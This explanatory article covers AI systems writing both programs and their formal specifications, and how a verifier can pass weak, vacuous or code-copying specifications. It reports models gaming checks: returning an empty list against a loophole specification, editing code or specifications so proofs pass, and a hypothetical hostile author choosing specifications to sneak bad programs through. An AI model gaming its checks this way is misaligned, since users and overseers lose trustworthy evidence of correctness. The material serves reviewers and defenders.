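# When an AI system writes the specification its own output is checked against

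## What a verifier checks when one AI system writes both program and specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written statement requires. Engineers have applied it to an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library, but it stayed rare because people had to write the statement, the program and the proof by hand. Language models can now do part of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal statements of thousands of small programming tasks and asked for a program with a proof. They report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs.

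Bursuc and colleagues gave the models the formal statement, which is the program's specification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several newer tools in which the model also writes the specification. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as "sort this list", and the tool returns a program, a specification and a proof. Software called a verifier then accepts the program only if it can establish that the program meets its specification.

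Verifiers differ in how much of the proof they find automatically. Dafny, which is its own programming language, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The solver looks for the proof, so the author adds only hints. In Lean, the author writes the proof as explicit steps, and Lean checks them.

### A small method and its contract

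The following Dafny method finds the smallest number in an array.

```
method Smallest(s: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires s.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < s.Length ==> m <= s[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < s.Length && m == s[k]
{
  m := s[0];
  var seen := 1;
  while seen < s.Length
    invariant 1 <= seen <= s.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < seen ==> m <= s[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < seen && m == s[k]
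  {
    if s[seen] < m { m := s[seen]; }
    seen := seen + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the input must meet for the program's guarantee to apply. Here, the array must have at least one element. The two `ensures` lines form the postcondition, which is what the program guarantees about its output for every input that meets the precondition. The result `m` must be no larger than any element and must be one of the elements. The precondition and postcondition together make up the specification, which programmers often call a contract.

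Everything between the outer braces is ordinary code except for the `invariant` lines. An invariant is a claim that holds on every iteration of the loop. It is part of the proof and has no effect on the running program. Course notes from the University of Maryland derive the invariant for a similar method from the postcondition, by replacing the array's length with the loop counter. With these invariants, Dafny can prove the contract for every non-empty array. Changing the `<` in the `if` line to `>` makes Dafny reject the method.

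A test checks less than a verifier does, because it runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected one. The test oracle is the part of the test that determines what counts as correct. Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* treats even an oracle as a formalised piece of the user's intent. This is reasonable because the test "for [3, 1, 2], expect 1" amounts to a contract whose precondition only one input meets and whose postcondition only one output meets.

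The trusted base of a check is everything that must be right for a pass to mean what it should. For `Smallest`, it includes Dafny, the solver behind it (Z3) and the compiler that turns the method into executable code. It does not include the invariants, since a wrong invariant makes the check fail. But if someone deletes the second `ensures` line, the check still passes, with a smaller guarantee and no warning. So for anyone who wants the program to do a particular job, the trusted base also includes the specification and, when a model writes the specification, the model.

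### The step from specification to wish

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, put the gap into formulas, which in slightly simpler notation run as follows. Let p be the program. Write W(x) for the outputs the user would accept on input x, and A(x) for the outputs the specification allows. The verifier proves this:

- for every x that meets the precondition, p(x) is in A(x).

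The user wants this:

- for every x the user has in mind, p(x) is in W(x).

To get from the first line to the second, we also need to know that the precondition admits every input the user has in mind and that, on those inputs, A(x) contains nothing outside W(x). The verifier can establish neither, because W is in somebody's head, not in the file. Usually the only record of it is a sentence or two of English.

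*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) considers a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one 2, or [1, 3, 4], removing both. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading, and the programmer had meant the second. A program that keeps one 2 could be proved correct against the first postcondition and still be the wrong program, and no further proof would reveal the mistake. Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right, and that everything else, including tests, cross-checks and scores, is a proxy.

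This problem predates AI. IronFleet is a distributed system that its developers wrote and verified in Dafny. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the implementation ensured that it did. Other researchers later removed this guarantee with a small patch, and the broken version still verified. When an AI system writes the specification, the AI leaves any such gap, whereas IronFleet's was left by people who knew what they were building and had every reason to get it right.

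### Counting the outputs a specification allows

Silva and colleagues give definitions that make "too loose" precise. Take a specification S with precondition P and postcondition Q. The admissible inputs are those that satisfy P. For an admissible input x, the allowed outputs are

A_S(x) = the set of all y for which Q(x, y) holds.

Everything then depends on the size of this set.

- S is **strong** if at least one input is admissible and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every admissible x.
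- S is **weak** if A_S(x) has more than one member for some admissible x.
- S is **vacuous** if no input is admissible.
- S is **infeasible** if A_S(x) is empty for some admissible x.

The contract of `Smallest` is strong because a non-empty array has exactly one least value. Without its second `ensures` line, the contract is weak. On [4, 7] it would allow 4 or any smaller integer, so a program that returns one less than the minimum would pass. Deleting the `requires` line instead makes the contract infeasible, because an empty array has no element for `m` to equal. Changing the precondition to `s.Length < 0` makes the contract vacuous, so a body consisting of `m := 7` verifies.

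Infeasible contracts do the least harm, since no program can pass them. The others can let a wrong program through. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a contract that a model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. For a lowercase letter, the contract requires only that the result lie between A and Z, so it allows 26 outputs when only one is correct. For any other admissible input, it allows any character. The verifier, OpenJML, accepted this contract and also accepted one that contained only `ensures true`.

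Sorting is a better running example because its specification can be wrong to varying degrees. If we consider only outputs of length 3 with entries from {0, 1, 2}, the input [0, 0, 2] has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidate outputs.

| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for [0, 0, 2] | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | 27 | one that writes [2, 1, 0] |
| the output is sorted | 10 | one that fills the list with zeros |
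| sorted, with the same set of values as the input | 2 | one that keeps one copy of each value and repeats the largest to fill the space |
| sorted, with the same values equally often | 1 | none |

The ten sorted lists are 000, 001, 002, 011, 012, 022, 111, 112, 122 and 222. Only 002 and 022 use exactly the values 0 and 2, and only 002 has two zeros and one 2. The entries are restricted to three values only to keep the counts finite. Over all the integers, the first two counts are infinite, while the last two are still 2 and 1.

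On an input without repeated values, such as [2, 0, 1], the third row's specification, "sorted, with the same set of values", also allows exactly one output of the same length as the input. Someone who tried it only on such lists would wrongly conclude that it was strong. Strength is a claim about every admissible input, so Silva and colleagues ask for a machine-checkable certificate before they call a specification strong.

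The second row is also realistic. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends stricter checking of AI-written code, offers a sample test for a sorting function. The test feeds the function randomly generated lists and checks only that each element of the result is no larger than the next, so a function that returns the empty list every time passes. Appel (2013) used the same gap in coursework. Students had to prove in Dafny that a bogus sort meets the "sorted" postcondition, and could then strengthen the specification to rule it out. The one-line fix, in the notation of the University of Porto's course notes, is `multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`, where a multiset records how often each value occurs.

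Related tasks also need a clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification for a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others in place. It has a clause for the sorted positions, a clause for the untouched ones, and the rearrangement clause. Without the rearrangement clause, a program could write zeros into every third position and pass.

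A specification's strength depends only on which outputs it allows, not on what the user wants. A specification that requires descending order, with each value appearing as often as in the input, allows only [2, 0, 0] for the input [0, 0, 2]. It is therefore as strong as a specification can be, but it is useless to someone who wanted ascending order. A weaker specification is sometimes the right one. For example, if the user would be happy with any position at which a value occurs, the specification can rightly allow several positions.

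### Correctness, completeness and a muddle of names

Comparing a specification with what the user wanted therefore requires a second pair of terms. A specification is correct if it accepts all the behaviour the user intended, and complete if it rejects behaviour the user did not intend. All four postconditions in the sorting table are correct, since each allows [0, 0, 2], but only the last is complete. The terms come from Endres and colleagues, who observe that `true` is a correct postcondition for any program.

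An example from Agarwal and colleagues shows both failures and a third, infeasibility, that is easier to miss. The task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, counting from zero, or to return −1 if the number is absent. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that requires only that the returned position hold a 20 is incomplete, because it also allows 2 and 3. A postcondition that leaves out the −1 case is both incorrect and infeasible, because it allows no answer when the user searches for 24.

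A program can also verify wrongly if the postcondition is perfect but the precondition is "the array is strictly increasing". This excludes sorted arrays with repeats, though a reader could easily take it to mean just "sorted". In an array without repeats, the leftmost occurrence is the only one, so a program that returns any occurrence will verify. On the array above, that program may well return 2. A precondition that is too narrow therefore has the same effect as a postcondition that is too loose, because the contract doesn't limit what the program does with inputs the precondition excludes.

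An incorrect specification wastes time by blocking good programs, while an incomplete one lets bad programs through with a proof that they meet the specification.

Many papers use the terms "soundness" and "completeness", but they do not agree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues call that completeness, and call a specification sound if it accepts nothing invalid. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models write code, specification and proof in Lean, follows Agarwal and colleagues' usage for postconditions but reverses the terms for preconditions, as do Wang and colleagues. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming tasks, follows Lahiri's usage for postconditions and Agarwal and colleagues' for preconditions.

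| Work | Postcondition accepts every intended output | Postcondition rejects unintended outputs | Precondition admits every valid input | Precondition excludes invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | correctness | completeness | – | – |
| Lahiri | soundness | completeness | – | – |
| *VeriContest* | soundness | completeness | completeness | soundness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | completeness | soundness | completeness | soundness |
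| Ye and colleagues | completeness | soundness | soundness | completeness |
| Wang and colleagues | completeness | soundness | soundness | completeness |

The last two rows make sense because Ye and colleagues judge a contract by which programs it lets through. A contract that covers more inputs lets fewer programs through, so a wide precondition counts towards soundness. Still, readers can't interpret a claim that "90% of the specifications were sound" without looking up the definition of soundness.

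### Three kinds of author

How much a pass should reassure someone who did not write the specification depends on how the program and the specification came to agree. When one model writes both the specification (as specifier) and the program (as implementer), there are three cases to distinguish.

The first author is trying to do the task and sometimes gets it wrong. If its mistakes in the program and the specification were unrelated, the verifier would catch most of them, because a wrong program rarely happens to meet a right specification. But the mistakes can have a common cause. A model that misreads "remove duplicates" when writing the program may misread it the same way when writing the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines a form of this problem in which models write specifications for C programs that are already wrong.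 Most failures were harmless because the specification did not verify against the bad code. Among those that did verify, the model had more often followed the faulty code than written a specification that was too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 misled against 12 weak in one group of programs and 21 against 13 in another. These numbers are small, and a model that reads someone else's bug is not quite in the position of a model that wrote the bug. Still, they suggest that a model's errors in the program and the specification tend to match.

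If an AI system is rewarded during training whenever the verifier accepts its work, it can earn that reward by writing a better program or by writing a specification that demands less. The second is often easier, and training reinforces whatever passes, so the system can learn to write weaker specifications without any intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about leaderboards, where a tool that produces looser contracts can look more successful.

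To guard against this kind of behaviour, Bursuc and colleagues screened model-translated specifications for postconditions that had been reduced to `ensures true`. They also screened solutions for ways around the proof, including some that models had used in their own experiments. They used existing models as they were, so their work documents the behaviour but does not establish its cause. Ye and colleagues guarded against a subtler version, in which the model writes a specification that repeats its program, making the proof trivial. They required the proof to succeed against a reference specification instead. When they gave models correct code and asked for a specification, a manual inspection found no sign of copying, but that experiment used 2025 models and did not reward them for passing.

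The third author means to get a bad program accepted. If it chooses specifications so that its bad programs pass as often as its good ones, the result of the check gives no information about whether a program is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that an author submits 1,000 packages, 900 with a good program and 100 with a bad one, and that 80% of the good ones pass. If the author is merely fallible, perhaps 20% of the bad ones pass too. The check then accepts 720 good programs and 20 bad ones, which reduces the share of bad programs from 10% to under 3%. If the author instead chooses specifications so that 80% of the bad ones pass, the check accepts 720 good programs and 80 bad ones, and the share stays at 10%.

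The third author controls that likelihood for everything it writes. It picked the specification knowing what the program does. It also picked the tests, the comments, the plain-English summary of what the contract guarantees, and the answer it gives when somebody asks whether the specification is faithful. None of these can count as evidence that its program is good, because it would have supplied all of them anyway. (A person can still read the specification and form a view, but then the evidence is that person's judgement, with its own limits.)

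A proof from a hostile author is as good as any other, because the verifier checks it without relying on whoever wrote it. Silva and colleagues used a Claude agent to complete 336 of their certificates of strength and weakness, and they did not have to trust the agent, because a separate validator checked each one. No such validator exists for the claim that a specification is what the user wanted.

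The files may not show which kind of author wrote a weak specification. Suppose a sorting contract requires a sorted output with the same set of values as the input. A fallible author could write it by forgetting about repeats. A rewarded author could have drifted into it because it is easier to prove than the full version. An author trying to get a bad program accepted would have good reason to prefer it to `true`, because it looks thorough and behaves perfectly on any list without repeated values, but still accepts a program that turns [0, 0, 2] into [0, 2, 2].

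## How an AI-written specification can pass and still say too little

A reviewer can often tell from the files how a specification is weak, even though the files may not show why someone wrote it that way. A verifier accepts all six of the failures below, but most leave a sign that a reviewer can learn to recognize.

### A postcondition that asks for little or nothing

The plainest case, `ensures true`, is easy to spot. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, gives a contract for absolute value that looks more reasonable. With the variables renamed, it is:

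```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  y := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this because 0 is not negative, and it would also accept `y := 7`. The weakness is visible in the postcondition, which never mentions the input `x` and so lets the program compute `y` without using `x`. Adding `ensures y == x || y == -x` leaves exactly one allowed output for each `x`.

A postcondition can use the input and still be partial. Bursuc and colleagues show a model exploiting a specification from an existing benchmark, CLEVER, for a function that should sort a list and remove repeats. One clause requires the result to be in order. The other clause, again with the names changed, is the first of these two lines, and the second line is a version that works:

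```
∀ v, v ∈ out ↔ (v ∈ inp ∧ out.count v = 1)
∀ v, (v ∈ out ↔ v ∈ inp) ∧ out.count v ≤ 1
```

The first line requires that a value be in the output if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. If the program leaves a value out, that value occurs zero times, so both sides are false and the requirement holds. The model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. Any sorted list of distinct input values also passes, so for [3, 1, 3] the specification allows [], [1], [3] and [1, 3].

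The sign is harder to see here because every symbol looks relevant. The clause partly compares the output with itself, which a reviewer can catch by substituting the empty list for `out` and working through each clause.

A requirement can also be weaker than its name suggests. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes using AI to help formalise a theorem about how far data can be compressed for a given amount of distortion. For the case exactly at the limit, the AI used a condition called `isAchievable` instead of the stricter `isAchievablePointwise`. The researchers noticed this when they checked the statement, and they corrected it before completing the proof. Someone who reads only the theorem is unlikely to notice the problem, because the difference is in the definitions of the two conditions.

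### A precondition that leaves out ordinary inputs

Repairing the postcondition of `Abs` doesn't help if the author also narrows the precondition:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
{
  y := x;
}
```

The body of `Abs` returns its input unchanged. Dafny accepts it because the contract excludes negative numbers, the only ones that absolute value changes. If other Dafny code calls `Abs`, the verifier requires proof that `x` is not negative. Code outside Dafny can call `Abs` without that check, and if it passes −5, it gets −5 back.

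Preconditions are often legitimate. Vojdani tested a Dafny version of `Abs`, which uses unbounded integers, against a Java version on 1,000 inputs. The results differed only for −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit in a 32-bit integer. An author can list that value as an exception in the postcondition or exclude it in the precondition, and Java has a method for each choice (`abs` and `absExact`). The author can explain either choice in a sentence. A restriction is a sign of trouble when neither the request nor the machine's limits account for it.

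One example is lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean in 2026. Its main theorem originally applied only to data smaller than 1 GiB. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, calls the limit a "proof engineering artifact". The AI's proof used "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take, and the AI chose a limit that was enough to finish it. By June, slides from Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, showed a version in which the caller sets the maximum size.

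Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) points out that human programmers also sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier, and that the code may still work when those assumptions don't hold. lean-zip may have handled a 2 GiB file correctly, but the theorem was no evidence that it did.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

The next method should return the number of seats left after a group booking.

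```
method Book(seats: int, group: int) returns (left: int)
  requires 0 < group <= seats
  requires seats < 10
  requires group >= 10
  ensures left == seats - group
{
  left := 7;
}
```

Each `requires` line is plausible, and any two can hold together, but the three contradict each other because a group of at least ten does not fit into fewer than ten seats. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the contract is vacuous and Dafny accepts 7 or any other number.

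An axiom is a statement that the author declares true without proof. If axioms contradict each other, every theorem that can use them becomes provable, including false ones, whereas a precondition affects only one method.

If a contract's assumptions contradict each other, no input can meet them all. A reviewer can check for this by asking for one valid example input with every contract, and the verifier can help find contradictions, so this should be one of the first checks to run.

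### A postcondition that restates the code

This method decides whether a year is a leap year.

```
method IsLeap(y: int) returns (b: bool)
  ensures b == (y % 4 == 0 && y % 100 != 0)
{
  b := y % 4 == 0 && y % 100 != 0;
}
```

The method wrongly returns `false` for 2000, which was a leap year because it is divisible by 400. Dafny accepts the method because the postcondition contains the same expression, which omits the 400-year rule.

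By most measures, this specification looks excellent. It is strong because it allows exactly one output for every year. It also does well against mutants, which are copies of a program deliberately changed to test a specification. Dafny rejects every mutant that gives a different answer from the original for even one year, such as one that changes 4 to 5 or `&&` to `||`. This includes the mutant that adds `|| y % 400 == 0`, even though that change makes the program correct.

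If the author copies the specification from the program, the set of allowed outputs A(x) contains only the program's own output p(x). The verifier then proves only that p(x) equals p(x), which is true of any program. The reviewer still has to show that p(x) is in W(x), the set of outputs the user would accept.

When a specification only repeats the code, proving it adds no independent evidence that the program is right, even if it is. In CC (2026), *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, a function `add` returns `a + b`, and a theorem called `add_correct` states that `add a b = a + b`. The proof unfolds the definition and ends with `rfl` (reflexivity), because the two sides are then identical. CC points out that the theorem covers all natural numbers, which no set of tests could do. But if the function had mistakenly returned `a + b + 1` and the theorem had copied the mistake,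 the same proof would have gone through. A single test expecting 3 from 1 and 2 would have failed, because the 3 did not come from the code.

A model can copy a program's behaviour into its specification without anyone intending it. The pipeline in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) first generates a program from the user's request, then generates a specification from both the request and the program. This order is useful because the verifier needs facts about the program's loops and variables to find a proof. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* rightly says that the code can supply names, control flow and loop structure, but the request must determine the behaviour. A model given both may still take the behaviour from the code, and the C pipeline adds a filter that compares verified results with the request.

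*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has the system write the specification first, from the request and the function's signature, and then write a program to meet it. A mistake in the program therefore can't get into the specification, but any misreading of the request in the specification will carry over into the program.

A program can still make a good specification. De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct, having the AI write a fast one, and proving that they always give the same result. The proof is useful because a reviewer can read the simple program instead of the complicated one, so its value depends on how different the two are. *WybeCoder* (2026) uses the term "specification leakage" for tasks where a model can read the program straight off the specification, leaving only a proof by reflexivity. To prevent this, the paper allows specifications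 written as plain functions but requires the program to use loops and changing variables, and it uses a language model to enforce the rule.

Writing the specification in a different form from the program protects against coding slips, such as a loop that stops one step early, but not against a misunderstanding that both share. If a leap-year program with nested branches and a one-line formula used to check it both lacked the 400-year rule, the program would still pass the check.

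A specification can score well for repeating a bug. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a tool that writes a plain-language description of finished code and counts the description as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. This test suits someone who wants to preserve a program's behaviour, but because the leap-year method omits the 400-year rule, the test would favour a description that also omits it over the correct one.

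A specification may only be restating the program if the same constants and branches appear in the same order in both, if the proof is a single `rfl`, or if each change to the program brings a matching change to the specification. A shared helper function is easier to miss. If the body sets `b := Rule(y)` and the postcondition requires `b == Rule(y)`, the check won't catch any error in `Rule`. The remedy is to get a few expected answers from outside both files. For `IsLeap`, a calendar for the year 2000 is enough.

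### Parts of the system that no theorem covers

A verifier checks the theorems it is given, and Lean does not require every function to have one. In this simplified sketch, the theorem concerns `compress` and `decompress` and has no bearing on `readEntry`:

```
def readEntry (h : Handle) : IO ByteArray := do
  let n ← sizeFromHeader h
  h.read n

theorem round_trip (d : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
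    (small : d.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress d level) = .ok d := ...
```

Both parts are based on lean-zip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. CC counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes between February and April 2026. The theorem is that compressing data smaller than 1 GiB, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura reports similar theorems for the gzip format and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip both use.

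In April 2026, a programmer tried to break the verified library and published the results on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't know it was verified. The agent then fuzzed the library, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

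One of the two bugs found is in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files. A ZIP file's header gives the size of its compressed contents, and the parser tries to read that many bytes without checking whether the file is that long. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. No theorems covered the parser.

The second bug is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold in one word, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write past the end. This code is part of the trusted base of every Lean program that handles byte arrays.

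The blog's title drew objections on the forum Hacker News. Under bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a commenter called ctmnt replied that the programmer "found no bugs or errors in the proven code" and that the runtime is separate from the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. ctmnt is right, and *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* also acknowledges that both bugs lie outside what the proofs cover. The campaign found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is a good result for a compression library.

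A person who installs lean-zip also gets a parser and a runtime that the proofs don't cover. The claim in Lean's June slides that the AI "proved the code correct" could easily be read as covering the whole library. A function that handles outside input but appears in no theorem is a warning sign. An author trying to get a bad program accepted could put the fault in such a function, and every theorem would still hold.

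The theorem also leaves a good deal open about the functions it does cover. These two functions satisfy it:

```
def compress (d : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) := d
def decompress (d : ByteArray) := .ok d
```

A compressor and decompressor that only copy their input would satisfy the round-trip theorem, though nothing gets smaller. So would a pair that share the same wrong code table, which would work with each other but not with other programs. Another commenter, akoboldfrying, noted in the same thread that people can call the decompressor on data that never went through the compressor, and the theorem doesn't guarantee what happens then. The fuzzing doesn't settle this either, because it reports crashes and memory errors, and a program can return the wrong data without either.

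lean-zip is not a copying program. De Moura reports that it passed zlib's existing test suite, which is evidence that it handles the real format. According to To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, the proofs also cover DEFLATE, Huffman coding (which gives frequent symbols shorter codes) and CRC32 (a checksum that detects damaged data). None of these accounts describes a theorem comparing the decompressor with a separately written formal description of DEFLATE. Such a description can exist, because Senjak (2018) wrote one in Coq, a proof system similar to Lean. No proof could establish that it matched the published standard, so Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of sample files.

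Theorems about a decompressor's internals can go further than a round trip and still leave gaps. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, which uses a table of numbered states. Each state produces one symbol and determines how many bits to read to find the next state. Language models helped prove that whenever the program builds a table, it has four properties:

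- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states.
- Every next state is a valid one.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there.

All four properties still hold if someone shuffles the rows of the table. In ImperialViolet's 16-state example, swapping rows 0 and 2 makes state 0 produce the symbol B instead of A, so the program would decode valid files wrongly. A program that never built a table would also satisfy the theorem. The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which ImperialViolet puts in ordinary unit tests, and comparing against them would catch both faults.

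*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* describes a 2026 project in which agents proved 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a C decompression library, while people kept control of the specifications. The paper lists the components covered and states that the results depend on preconditions and on contracts imported from elsewhere. A reviewer can compare that list with the code that will run.

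### A strong specification of the wrong behaviour

Vojdani retells a case from a tool built by researchers at Amazon and MIT, which turns requests into Dafny. A user asked for a sequence called fibfib, in which each term is the sum of the three before it, but typed n − 4 where n − 3 was meant. The definition then failed to verify, because computing term 3 required term −1. The model fixed the failure by adding a starting value for term 3:

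```
function FibFib(n: nat): nat {
  if n <= 1 then 0
  else if n <= 3 then 1
  else FibFib(n-1) + FibFib(n-2) + FibFib(n-4)
}
```

This definition verifies, and it fixes one output for every n. Its first five terms are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, as the user wanted, but the sixth is 3 when it should be 4. An efficient program could come with a meaningful proof that it computes this sequence, even though the sequence is the wrong one.

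The wrong behaviour can also be so close to the right one that experts miss the difference. Let's Prove Leftpad is a collection of verified programs that pad text to a given length. According to Computer Things, the proofs concern the number of characters the programming language counts, while users expect the text to line up on screen. The Lean version therefore adds too few dashes as padding for some Hebrew text with combining marks.

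Neither specification is loose, so testing wrong outputs against it won't help unless the reviewer already knows the right ones. In the fibfib case, one sign of the error was that the model changed the specification instead of the program after a failed check. The specification also contained a starting value the user had never given. The tool caught the error by having a model translate the Dafny back into ordinary language for comparison with the request.

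| Failure | Sign | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial or partial postcondition | A clause ignores the input, or an empty or constant output satisfies it | Try wrong outputs against the postcondition |
| Precondition too strong | Neither the request nor the machine explains a restriction | Evaluate the precondition on ordinary inputs |
| Contradictory assumptions | Nobody can give an input that meets all of them | Ask the verifier to prove `false` from the assumptions |
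| Postcondition restates the code | Both use the same constants, branches or helper functions, or the proof is a single `rfl` | Compare a few outputs with answers from an outside source |
| Parts that no theorem covers | A function that handles outside input appears in no theorem | List the functions each theorem covers, then test and fuzz the rest |
| Strong specification of the wrong behaviour | The specification changed after a failed check, or has cases the user never asked for | Compare the specification with the request, using examples the user confirms |

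## First checks: altered files, unproved claims and contradictory assumptions

Before judging what a specification requires, a reviewer should confirm that nobody has changed it, that the verifier proved everything it appears to have proved, and that the assumptions can all hold at once. Software can do most of this. The file comparison comes first, because the later results mean little if they apply to a specification the reviewer didn't approve.

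### Keeping a fixed copy

An AI agent usually writes verified code by editing a file, running the verifier and editing again. If the specification is in that file, the agent can make a failing program pass by weakening the specification. The reviewer should therefore store the approved specification where the agent can't write, and check the final program against that copy. This is worth doing even when the AI wrote the specification, because it prevents changes while the agent looks for a proof, though it doesn't improve the specification itself.

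A comparison can be too lenient. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes a Dafny program, reads the error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. The system extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from the original file and rejects any attempt that is missing one. It allows new clauses because helper methods need their own contracts.

An extra precondition can weaken a specification, though extra postconditions do no harm. An attempt at `Smallest`, the minimum-finding method from earlier, could keep all three original clauses and add `requires s.Length == 1`, and the body `m := s[0]` would then meet the contract. The scoring rule for Breen and colleagues' own benchmark is stricter and rejects any change to the specification provided.

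An agent can also change what a clause requires without editing the clause itself. If the contract contains `ensures Sorted(out)` and the agent redefines `Sorted` as `true`, the clause no longer requires anything. Breen and colleagues have a second model look for such changes. Comparing the definitions as well as the clauses would find them without relying on a model's judgement.

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language that avoids the problem by regenerating the specification. The programmer writes only a specification, which a translator turns into Dafny definitions and a list of things to prove. A model then fills in the program and the proofs. Before checking the result, the translator regenerates the Dafny specification from the programmer's source file, so edits to the earlier Dafny version have no effect. It also requires every item on the list to appear in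 the model's file word for word, except for the bodies the model had to write. The check therefore relies on the translator and the source file, which the model must not be able to change.

Lean has a similar tool called Comparator. The reviewer puts the theorem in a "challenge" file, and Comparator checks that the submission proves that exact statement. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns against compiling the submission before running Comparator, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles and could tamper with the machine that will later check it.

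*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) shows how much a fixed copy may need to contain. AI agents helped formalise a theorem from quantum complexity theory in Lean. The researchers then exported to a single file the theorem and every definition it depends on outside Lean's mathematics library. Anyone can regenerate that file and confirm it matches the certified version byte for byte.

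The researchers changed the statement of the published theorem to repair it. The final version requires a parameter k to be at least 400md instead of md, and it adds the condition that k is positive. A comparison of the two versions only shows that something changed, so a person still has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

When the task is to prove an existing program correct, the program needs the same protection. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to add invariants to a loop that began with `b := a+1`. The model changed this line to `b := a` and supplied the invariant `a <= b <= n`. The change made the proof easier, because the invariant now holds at the start whenever `a <= n`, while the original line requires `a < n`.

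DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the added annotations, then requires the remaining code to be identical to the original. Banerjee and colleagues report that the improvised checks in an earlier benchmark, DafnyBench, missed some alterations. The benchmark's method for removing annotations also left 70 of its 782 programs unable to compile. Both problems are reasons to compare parsed programs instead of matching text.

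### Claims the verifier accepts without proof

Dafny and Lean both let an author leave a claim unproved. This is useful during development, when a programmer may want to finish one part before starting another, but in finished work, each unproved claim is a gap in the proof.

| Construct | Effect | Where a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny: `assume P` | Dafny relies on P from that line on | Search of the source |
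| Dafny: `{:axiom}` | Dafny accepts a declaration's contract as given | Search of the source |
| Dafny: `{:extern}` | Dafny trusts a contract for code written elsewhere | Search of the source |
| Dafny: `{:verify false}` | Dafny skips the proof of that declaration | Search of the source |
| Lean: `sorry` | A placeholder stands in for a proof | `sorryAx` in the list of axioms |
| Lean: `axiom` | Lean accepts a statement as given | The axiom's name in the list |
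| Lean: native evaluation | Lean trusts the result of running compiled code | `Lean.trustCompiler` in the list |
| Lean: `implemented_by`, `extern` | The compiled program may run different code from the code in the theorem | Search of the source |

Breen and colleagues' system searches each attempt for all four Dafny constructs before it runs the verifier. If it finds one, it returns the offending lines to the model. Henniger and colleagues run a similar search. Both searches are fast because they don't require understanding the program, but they find only what the researchers listed.

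For example, a method called `Find` in a post on Dafny's website has a contract but no body, and it uses none of the four constructs. The verifier still lets other code rely on the contract, so a reviewer should also search for methods without bodies.

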